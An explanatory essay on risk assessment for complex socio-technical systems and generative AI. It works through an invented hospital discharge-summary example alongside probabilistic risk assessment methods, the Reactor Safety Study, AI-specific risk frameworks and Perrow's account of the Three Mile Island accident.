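# Assessing Complex Risk in Socio-Technical Systems and in Generative AI

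## Risk, uncertainty and interacting components

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. One long-established way to do this is to divide a system into parts, work out how each might fail and add up the results. This works less well for socio-technical systems, in which technology, people, organisations and rules jointly produce the outcome. Examples include hospital wards and almost any workplace that uses generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other content from patterns in its training data). In these systems, interactions between parts can cause harm even when every part does what its maker intended.

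The hospital in this example and all its numbers are invented. It discharges 20,000 patients a year and sends each patient's family doctor a discharge summary, a letter covering what the ward found, what it did and which drugs the patient should now take. A generative model drafts the summary from the patient record. A second model compares the draft with the record and flags any mismatches. A hospital clinician then reads and signs the draft. The family doctor, who saw none of the hospital stay, acts on it by renewing prescriptions or ordering blood tests.

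### Three questions and a set of triplets

Specialists have never agreed on what "risk" means. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define the word. The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, still treat this as the traditional definition.

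One answer to all three is a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of such answers:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each scenario is a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and the categories should not overlap. The damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and money. Kaplan also used s₀ for the scenario in which everything goes as planned, and advised analysts to write that one down first. For the hospital, s₀ is a summary that matches the record and a family doctor who acts on it correctly. The table below lists three departures from s₀, with frequencies per year instead of probabilities because the hospital repeats the same activity thousands of times.

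| Scenario | Times a year | Patients each time | Times a year with at least this many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary lists a drug that the ward had stopped | 4 | 1 | 4.52 |
| The drafting model mixes up two patients' notes | 0.5 | 2 | 0.52 |
| A model update strips kidney warnings from a week's summaries | 0.02 | 40 | 0.02 |

The last column is the running total of the frequencies, added from the bottom row up. Plotting these totals against damage and smoothing the plot gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

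Risk is often expressed as a single number, probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this definition alongside the triplets, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, similarly defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. For the hospital, the expected harm is 4 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.8 patients a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this approach misleading because multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent mishap. Here, the failed update contributes 0.8 and the mixed-up notes contribute 1.0, so the update seems less serious, although it is the only event in the table that could harm forty people before anyone noticed.

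A single curve does not show how uncertain the frequencies are. A frequency of 0.02 a year means once in fifty years, and nobody has observed this system for that long. Kaplan and Garrick therefore replace the single figure with a probability curve over the possible frequencies φᵢ, which turns each triplet into ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ⟩. For example, an analyst might be 90 per cent confident that bad updates of this kind occur less often than once in five years but unable to say much more.

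A list of risk scenarios can omit one that nobody has thought of. Critics had raised this against the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. They argued that the possible scenarios are infinite, so any written list must leave some out, and that the missing ones are the frightening ones. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category, sₙ₊₁, for everything not on the list. They argued that its frequency can be estimated with Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence), since there is always the evidence that nothing in the category has happened yet.

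The strength of that evidence depends on how much experience it is based on. Suppose the hospital has issued 5,000 summaries without an unlisted failure. If the true rate were 3 in 5,000, the chance of seeing no such failures would be only about 5 per cent, so higher rates look implausible. But a rate of 3 in 5,000 would still mean twelve such failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the next summary comes from the same system as the last 5,000, which is no longer true once the drafting model is replaced with a new version. And the method estimates how often failures in the residual category occur but not how much damage they do, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that for events nobody has described.

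### Measuring a risk, accepting it, and finding where it comes from

A risk is quantifiable if people can list its possible outcomes and support their probabilities with evidence. Deciding whether to accept it is a value judgement about the available options. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes a risk only in return for something. A small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk, or if an inexpensive measure would reduce it, and a much larger one may be acceptable if it brings enough benefit. An acceptable risk is therefore one that people judge to be low enough, or to bring enough benefit, to take without reducing it further. Some regulators use degrees of tolerability instead of a plain yes or no.

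Suppose that before the hospital bought its AI system, staff typed the discharge summaries by hand. Ten years of records show that they listed a drug that had been stopped once in every thousand discharges, or twenty times a year. This risk is about as well measured as such risks get. Even so, it was unacceptable if a pharmacist could have caught nearly all of those errors in a few minutes a day.

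Complex risk is risk produced by interactions among causes, conditions, responses or other risks, so that the whole differs from the sum of the parts. In climate science, *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (2021) similarly sorts risks by how their drivers, and whole risks, interact. "Complex" describes where the risk comes from, and such risk can still be measured, at least in part. Suppose the hospital plants errors in some drafts as a test. Clinicians miss one planted error in ten when they know that no machine has checked the draft, but three in ten when the second model has passed it, because they read less carefully after the check. If the four cases a year in the table assumed the more careful reading, the better figure is twelve. The test measures this part of the risk, but not how the same clinicians will read after three more years with the tool, or how clinicians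 who trained with it will read.

Flehmig and colleagues tried to include the interaction between components in the formula. They multiply the set of triplets by a factor greater than 0 and no more than 2. The factor is below 1 when the AI system, its operators and their organisation fit together well, and above 1 when they fit badly. To set it, an assessor has to consider training and safety culture as well as the equipment. But an assessor cannot tell from a single factor for the whole system which scenario a bad fit makes worse, and multiplying by it does not add scenarios that are missing from the list.

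### Knight's distinction

Everything so far has assumed that the analyst can get probabilities. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, doubted that this is usually possible. He reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for what cannot. With risk, the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases is known, by calculation or from past statistics. A situation involving uncertainty is too nearly unique to be grouped with other cases.

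Knight distinguished three sources of probability. The chance of throwing a six follows from the die itself, without any trials. The chance that a building burns down cannot be derived this way, but an insurer can measure it by sorting buildings into classes and counting fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method and has to rely on an estimate. Knight did not think the boundaries between the three were sharp. Someone could tabulate how other enlarged factories fared by accepting a loose enough likeness between them, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone basing the decision on the result.

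The risks in the hospital's table span this whole range. Stopped drugs appear in many summaries, so an audit can count them as the insurer does. A harmful model update is much closer to the factory's case, because there have been few updates and each differed from the last. Yet the table lists 4 and 0.02 in the same column, which makes them look equally reliable.

Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, which doesn't require a record of similar cases. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a person would have of drawing number 632 or lower from a thousand numbered coupons, and they use the same scale for events that can happen only once. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probability. Two rational people with the same evidence should assign the same probability, whatever their temperaments, but that probability changes with the evidence.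 Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox and so would have seen no risk in reaching inside.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Kaplan and Garrick use "uncertainty" for any state of not knowing. In their example, an heir who may receive one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. Knight conceded that the distinction makes no difference to how someone acts when facing a single isolated decision. It does matter to anyone who pools cases. An insurer can treat fire losses as a fixed cost if it knows how often fires occur, but not if it is guessing.

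*On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports a harsher view from Stirling, who argued in 2007 that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. That seems too strong for the hospital as a whole, given how many things an audit can count. It seems about right for the row about model updates, unless the analyst shows the wide spread of belief behind the 0.02.

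The same difficulty is worse for AI models that people can use for almost any task. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati point out in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that anyone who knows a model writes code can foresee that somebody will try to make it write malicious code, but cannot assign a probability to that before the model is in wide use. It is also hard to estimate exposure (who is in harm's way) or vulnerability (how easily the harm would hurt them) when the uses are still unknown.

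### Feedback, nonlinearity and emergence

The term "socio-technical system" comes from researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London who studied work in English coal mines in the mid-twentieth century. Flehmig and colleagues stress that the social and technical elements depend on each other. For example, an alert from an AI system prompts an operator's next action. Three properties of such systems make it hard to assess their overall risk by adding up the risks of their parts.

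Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as part of its input. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence real prices, which are then used to make the next predictions. In the hospital, the signed summary becomes part of the patient record, which the drafting model takes as input at the patient's next admission. An error that a tired clinician missed therefore returns to the model as a signed, documented fact.

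Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. Flehmig and colleagues describe a minor sensor glitch that, combined with an operator's slight doubt, leads the operator to ignore a critical warning. Something similar could happen with the second model's flags. If it flags one draft in fifty, clinicians look into each flag. If the hospital makes it more sensitive and it flags one in three, clinicians may start clicking past the flags, and the stricter check would then catch fewer errors.

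Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and is not present in any component alone. Complacency is the example that Flehmig and colleagues use. It can grow out of a highly reliable AI system and inattentive, untrained operators, and no inspection of the software would turn it up. (AI researchers also call it emergence when a model suddenly acquires an ability as it grows larger. That concerns the model by itself, not the organisation around it.)

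These properties separate a complex system from a complicated one. A jet engine on a test stand is complicated because it has thousands of parts, but engineers who know the parts and how they fit together can work out how it will run. Kolt and colleagues take their definition of a complex system from Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way". Simon added that inferring the properties of the whole is not trivial, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. Much of the work on complex risk deals with cases where this inference is difficult but not impossible. The classification also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The software that files the hospital's letters is complicated, but a system that also includes the clinicians who sign them and the family doctors who act on them is complex.

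### What a generative AI system consists of

A generative AI system is a generative model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, checks, users and the organisation that operates it. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, by van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, lists the components in which risk can arise, based on 62 interviews with data and technology executives. The next table applies this list to the hospital.

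| Component | In the hospital | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that the model's developer collected | The developer |
| Foundation model (the general model underneath) | The drafting model; the checking model | The developer, through updates |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Rules on layout and on which drugs to list | The hospital |
| User prompt | The clinician's request for a summary | The clinician |
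| Retrieved data | The patient record | Everyone who writes in the record |
| Output | The draft | Nobody directly; it varies from run to run |
| Use | The signature; the family doctor's decisions | Clinicians and family doctors |

Some systems also have tools, such as access to a database or an ordering system. These tools can make a model an AI agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a given goal. The hospital's system only writes, but it would be an agent if it could also send the new prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself.

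Van der Meulen and colleagues call a risk "embedded" if it comes with the technology and "enacted" if it comes from an organisation's own choices about how to set up and use it. The distinction is useful for deciding whom to contact about a failure, but less useful when the failure has both kinds of cause, as when a developer's update changes how the model follows a system prompt that a hospital wrote for the previous version.

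Testing components one at a time is not enough to assess a system's risk. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, found that safety testing concentrated on what a model can do, and argued that this cannot show whether a capability leads to harm. For example, a test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether those errors mislead anyone depends on who reads the output and in what setting.

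An analyst could in principle study the interactions in advance, as engineers do with other machinery. This is unusually hard with generative AI, partly because its inputs, outputs and uses are open-ended. A patient record can contain abbreviations, pasted letters, errors from another hospital, and even text that the model wrongly processes as an instruction. The same record can also produce a different draft each time. Staff who have a tool for discharge summaries will eventually try it on insurance letters and patient leaflets, which nobody assessed.

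The model keeps changing, so an assessment that takes three months may describe a system that no longer exists. One executive told van der Meulen and colleagues that a model provider did not let its employees show customers a slide deck more than 48 hours old, because the contents would be out of date.

The people also change. Clinicians learn which kinds of error the drafting model tends to make and stop looking for others. A family doctor who used to ring the ward about anything odd in a letter may stop doing so after a year of tidy letters. Those calls were a safeguard that nobody had designed, and they would not have appeared on anyone's list of components.

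## Calculating risk from component failures

Serious accidents in nuclear plants or aircraft are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead breaks an accident into smaller events that happen often enough to count, or that an expert can at least estimate, then multiplies and adds their probabilities. It is the usual way to fill in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets for engineered systems.

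### From an initiating event to a total

The analyst starts with an initiating event, something that disturbs normal operation and leads to harm unless a safeguard stops it. In a reactor, this might be a broken pipe. In the hospital, it might be a draft that contradicts the patient record on something serious, such as by listing a blood thinner at ten times the right dose. Suppose this happens in 400 of the 20,000 drafts a year.

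An event tree then runs forward from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose the checking model and the clinician each miss a serious error with probability 0.01. (Clinicians missed far more of the planted errors in the earlier test, but most of those were minor.) Suppose also that the family doctor queries half of the serious errors that reach them. To keep the tree small, assume the hospital corrects every error that anyone notices.

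| Path through the tree | Probability, given the error | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The checker flags it | 0.99 | 396 |
| The checker misses it, the clinician catches it | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 3.96 |
| Both miss it, the family doctor queries it | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Both miss it, the family doctor acts on it | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00005 | 0.02 |

The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path:

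f(path) = f(initiating event) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability of that branch given everything that happened earlier on the path. The analyst multiplies each path's frequency by its harm, adds the results, and repeats this for every initiating event. In this tree, only the last path harms anyone, and it occurs about once in fifty years.

A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst picks an unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works back to the combinations of basic failures that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Let the top event be a signed letter with a dangerously wrong drug list. The drafting model may misread the record (M), the checker may overlook this (C) and so may the hurried clinician (H). But there is another possibility: the ward changed a drug and nobody recorded it (R).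 The two models and the clinician all work from the record, so a missing entry defeats each of them. The tree is therefore

(M OR R) AND (C OR R) AND (H OR R)

which simplifies to

R OR (M AND C AND H)

The combinations {R} and {M, C, H} are the minimal cut sets of this tree. A minimal cut set is a group of failures just large enough to cause the top event, so that removing any one of them would prevent it. With the figures above, M, C and H coincide 0.04 times a year. If the ward leaves a dangerous change out of the record once in 20,000 discharges, R adds one case a year, twenty-five times as many. A diagram of the hospital's process would show three layers of protection, but a single missing entry gets past all of them. Adding the two frequencies slightly overstates the total, because both cut sets could occur at once, but the difference is tiny when failures are rare.

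### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bounds

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, date the method's rise to the Apollo space programme. Its most famous early use was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number. Norman Rasmussen, its leader, hoped to estimate the overall risk of reactor accidents by combining the probabilities of a huge number of chains of component failures. Nobody had attempted this for a nuclear plant on such a scale. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that Stephen Hanauer, a government reactor expert, wondered whether anyone should dare to try before knowing how. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied widely. When the study came out, critics attacked its comparisons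 with other risks, its incomplete data, its calculations and its limited peer review.

The NRC commissioned a review of the study under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. According to the NRC's summary, they concluded that the study had in general greatly understated the error bounds on those probabilities. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said that his group had commended the study's method, and he agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but impossible to confirm by measurement.

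Supporters of the study disputed the review, though not all of it. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of 4. But it also found that the error bars, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were too small by a factor of 13. This is hard to reconcile with another EPRI conclusion, that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compares the study's predictions with operating experience, cites that conclusion.

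The NRC largely agreed with Lewis. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC as saying it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. Interest in the study's method revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and in April 1989 the NRC published a draft successor study of five plants and requested a peer review of it.

Error bounds of this kind tend to be too narrow because they account only for uncertainty in the inputs. An analyst puts a range on each component's failure rate and carries those ranges through the tree, but the tree itself may be wrong. It may leave out a path or treat two failures as independent when they are not.

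### When safeguards fail for the same reason

Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components or safeguards fail for one shared reason. The missing record entry is a common cause that an analyst can name and draw. To allow for causes that nobody has named, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share b of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable both safeguards together, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability q, then

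P(both fail) = ((1 − b)q)² + bq

In the hospital, q is 0.01. If no misses have a shared cause, b is 0 and the checker and the clinician both miss a serious error with probability 0.0001. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, b is 0.1 and the probability is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108, which is about eleven times as high. With 400 faulty drafts a year, the hospital would expect a dangerous letter roughly every two years and four months instead of every twenty-five years.

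Nearly all of this comes from the term bq, which limits how much the hospital gains by improving its safeguards. If it makes both safeguards ten times better, joint misses fall only about tenfold with b at 0.1, compared with a hundredfold under the assumption of independence. Adding a third checker that is open to the same shared causes cannot bring the original figure below 0.001, however good the checker is otherwise.

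The checker and the clinician can miss the same errors, because some wrong doses fit the rest of the letter well enough to look right to both, and some records contain scanned notes too disorganized for either to follow. The shared portion of failures could be much larger when many agents run on copies of one model. One safeguard can also weaken another without any shared cause. If clinicians miss errors three times as often once the checker has passed a draft, as the planted-error test suggested, the probability that both miss is 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.0003. Each branch of an event tree therefore needs a probability conditional on the earlier branches. The table above mistakenly used the clinician's ordinary miss rate.

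Estimating b is the hard part. Nuclear engineers can use long records of pumps and valves that failed together, but the hospital has no such record and would have to run tests. Suppose it plants 1,000 serious errors and finds no joint misses. The chance of that result is about 90 per cent if the safeguards are independent and about 34 per cent if b is 0.1. A thousand tests, which is a lot of work for a ward, would therefore barely distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of eleven.

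### Four assumptions under strain

Adding up component failures to estimate risk works if the analyst has listed every scenario that matters, the probabilities stay stable, the dependence between failures is known, and harm occurs only when some part fails. Interaction between parts makes all four conditions less likely to hold, some more than others.

Dependence is the most repairable. Besides the beta factor, analysts have Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an event or condition and each arrow shows that the probability of one depends on the other. Suppose that 5 per cent of the hospital's faulty drafts come from tangled records, and that the checker and the clinician each miss one error in ten in those. For each to have an overall miss rate of 0.01, they must miss only about one in 190 in the rest. Suppose too that, among records of the same type, their misses are independent.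 The probability that both miss is then

0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.0053² ≈ 0.00053

This is five times the independent figure, although neither safeguard influences the other. The analyst can represent this dependence by adding one node for "tangled record", but only if someone thinks to include it. Feedback is harder to model, because the arrows in a Bayesian network may not form a loop. If a signed error returns to the record and causes a model error at the next admission, the analyst has to draw the two admissions as separate stages.

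Analysts can partly correct for unstable probabilities through dynamic risk assessment, in which they recalculate the risk as conditions change and new data come in. The hospital could plant a few errors every month and update its estimate of how often clinicians miss them. With a large enough sample, this would show a gradual loss of attention. It would help less right after a model update, because last month's results would describe a different model.

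A failure rate also may not carry over from one setting to another. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested open-source guardrails, which are filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The guardrails targeted general categories of unsafe content and missed most of the risks specific to finance. A valve's failure rate varies with its surroundings too, but engineers usually know which conditions matter.

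Analysts cannot complete the list of scenarios by correcting the calculation, even if they add a residual category, because an event tree can branch only on events that someone has written down.

Assuming that harm needs a failed part can also lead analysts to miss risks. Suppose the hospital changes its instructions so that summaries leave nothing out. The drafting model writes four accurate pages, the checker finds no mismatch, the clinician signs, and the family doctor overlooks the one line asking for an urgent blood test. The analyst could blame the family doctor, or add "letter too long" to the fault tree as a basic event. Either would let the analyst calculate the risk, but only after somebody had noticed the problem, which a search for failed parts would not have revealed.

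### Carrying the method over to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that nobody can divide a modern neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a power grid, and they compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their version of PRA therefore replaces components with "aspects" of an AI system. These are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the access and connections through which it can act) and the domains of life where it could cause harm.

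Assessors take the aspects one at a time. They imagine raising one to its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well as well as harm from doing something badly, which goes some way towards dropping the assumption that a part must fail. For each scenario they write out a chain of steps from the aspect to the harm and estimate its likelihood by a product of conditional probabilities, for example:

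P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

They then place the scenario in one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom band covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that is still justified.

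Assessors can consider interactions in optional extra passes. They use a matrix of aspects to check whether pairs create a new path to harm or amplify an existing one. Groups of three or more produce too many combinations to work through, so assessors rely on known and imagined threats instead. For harm that spreads through society, the framework provides a catalogue of "propagation operators". In one example, an AI system makes skewed diagnoses, the small harms accumulate, other healthcare providers adopt similar models and so make correlated errors, and medical practice comes to depend on the systems. Assessors record each such development as a further scenario with its own severity and likelihood.

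These operators help people think of scenarios, but they are not equations, and the numbers for societal steps come mostly from structured expert judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for pathways that overlap, but leave standard tools for building them to future work. Unlike ordinary PRA, their summary report card shows the highest risk level found instead of a sum. Ten separate scenarios at one level therefore get the same headline rating as one, although together they could be nearly ten times as likely. A separate matrix, however, counts the scenarios. When the paper appeared, the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing, and full public case studies were planned but not yet available.

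The cyber-misuse models from SaferAI, a non-profit group working on AI risk management, are narrower and much more numerical. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. (A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method.) For each kind of attack they calculate

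annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

first for a world with negligible use of AI and then for attackers who have AI at a given level of skill. The measure of skill is the hardest task the AI can complete on one of two benchmarks: Cybench, made up of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, made up of real software vulnerabilities. To succeed, an attacker must get through every step of the attack, and the probability of each step depends on success in the previous one and on the AI's score. A Bayesian network holds these relations together. Murray and colleagues then use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the experts' ranges many times over and calculates the total each time. Within a draw, all the values come from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one factor stays pessimistic about the others.

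This requires many estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five invented experts. The language model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and its probabilities were close to the specialists'. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent, and the specialists' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times larger than the model's.

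With AI at the level of October 2025, modelled risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the language model's assessment that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

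Their network handles dependence between the steps of an attack fairly well, but it captures less of the interaction between attackers and everyone else. In the model, attackers improve as AI improves while defenders stay the same, although Murray and colleagues describe attackers, defenders and the police as continually adapting to one another. The method also doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack.

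Flehmig and colleagues use a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen to illustrate their factor for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The event tree branches on whether the AI predicts the danger, whether the operators respond and whether the shutdown works. A redesign adds one component that monitors the AI and another that checks the AI's input data. On the usual calculation this lowers the risk, because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues object that the additions also change the operators' job. If the monitor is poorly explained, or if its output conflicts with both the AI's prediction and an experienced operator's judgement, operators may respond worse than before, and the additions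 could raise the risk.

The objection is sound, but the factor is a poor way to address it. Flehmig and colleagues do not calculate a value for either design, and they say that the case is not a formal validation. They also concede that the ordinary formula can already include these influences, though not explicitly. An operator's confusion fits more naturally in the branch where the operator responds than in a multiplier on the whole tree. The factor's upper limit of 2 is also a problem, because in the hospital one overlooked dependence between two safeguards multiplied the frequency of dangerous letters by eleven.

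### What rough numbers are good for

Defenders of quantification can accept most of these criticisms. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can pinpoint where they disagree by using specific numbers, but not through qualitative assessment alone. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise say they aim to make assumptions explicit, not to achieve precision.

The SaferAI study provides good evidence for this. Its numerical estimates let Murray and colleagues find three problems that a verdict of "moderate risk" would probably have hidden. One expert had put a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another had given the same answer for every level of AI skill. The third problem was an odd fall in espionage risk, which the researchers traced to the shape of the language model's ranges.

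Publishing a figure exposes an assumption only if readers can trace the figure back to it. The Reactor Safety Study is a less successful precedent. It contained many figures, but according to the NRC's summary of the Lewis review, it was so unclear that readers had major difficulty following its reasoning, which crippled many attempts at peer review. The review also found that the executive summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

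Some assumptions are also not visible in the arithmetic. An analyst who multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 is assuming that b = 0, but the analyst and a colleague may both miss this unless the analyst writes it down, which also lets the colleague dispute it. A fault tree can be useful even before anyone has estimated a probability. The hospital's fault tree shows that a missing record entry defeats every safeguard.

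Numbers help in deciding what to fix first. If misses are independent, missing entries cause one dangerous letter a year and coinciding misses cause 0.04. Even if both figures were wrong by a factor of four in opposite directions, better record-keeping would still come first. But the hospital does not know b. If b is 0.1, coinciding misses cause 0.43 dangerous letters a year, and an error of a factor of three in either figure could reverse the order.

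## Why complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems the parts can affect one another in too many ways for anyone to list all the dangerous combinations in advance, as an event tree requires. He developed this idea, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and expanded it into a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). By "normal" he meant that the system cannot escape the possibility of such an accident, though it may be quite rare, as he explained in *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article.

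Perrow calls this kind of event a system accident. Two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that designers and trainers did not anticipate, and the combination defeats the safeguards. He contrasts it with the far more common component failure accident, in which a part breaks and the consequences are easy to understand.

### Interaction and coupling

Perrow sorts systems by how their parts interact and by how much slack there is between them. Interactions are linear when parts affect each other in an expected sequence. On an assembly line, for example, a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with another near the end. Interactions are complex when a component can also affect others outside the normal production sequence, a definition that *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces from Perrow's book. In a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may warm an earlier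 or later one. Other signs of complex interaction are feedback loops, components that serve several functions at once, and instruments that show only indirectly what is happening.

A system is tightly coupled when its parts depend on each other so closely and react so quickly that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, reorder the work or improvise a substitute. A university, for example, can find another teacher when one is absent and reverse a mistaken decision.

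Perrow placed about two dozen systems on a chart with these two dimensions. The table gives some of them.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

A dam failure is easy to understand but very hard to stop. A university produces unexpected interactions all the time, and even values them, but it has time to sort them out. Perrow expected system accidents in the top right-hand cell, which contains complex, tightly coupled systems, because failures there can be both baffling and fast.

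Perrow also thought that nobody could organise such a system well. Tight coupling requires centralised control, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system. But control also has to be decentralised when interactions are complex, because only the operators close to the equipment can work out how several small failures are interacting. A nuclear plant needs both, and he doubted that an organisation could provide both at once. The only clear solution he saw was a massive redesign that would make the plant less efficient. Where a single accident could kill hundreds of people, he thought society should redesign the system, shrink it or give it up.

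### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water in a closed loop under high pressure. Steam generators passed the heat to a second loop, where steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser controlled the pressure in the first loop and had a relief valve on top.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A reactor still produces some heat after it shuts down, so emergency pumps started in order to keep the steam generators supplied. An operator noticed that these pumps were running, but not that a closed valve in each of their two pipes was blocking the water. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes, by which time the steam generators had boiled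 dry.

Meanwhile the rising pressure had opened the relief valve, as it should, but the valve then stuck open and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The control panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took the signal to mean that it had closed. They might have realized their mistake from the high temperature of the drain pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they were used to the pipe being hot.

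With pressure falling, water around the core turned to steam and pushed other water up into the pressuriser. The plant had no gauge for the water level over the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators relied on the pressuriser's gauge, whose reading was rising, and concluded that the reactor had plenty of water. They had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, since that could damage the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that pumps had begun to inject automatically. More than a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and the computer's printout of events fell an hour and a half behind.

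Someone closed a backup valve after two hours and twenty-two minutes, and Perrow credits the insight of a new arrival. By then, over half the core had melted or soon would. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and thought the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. If the panel had shown that the relief valve was stuck open, they could have shut the backup valve within minutes. The misleading panel would have done no harm if the relief valve had closed. Each fault hid information the operators needed to recognise another.

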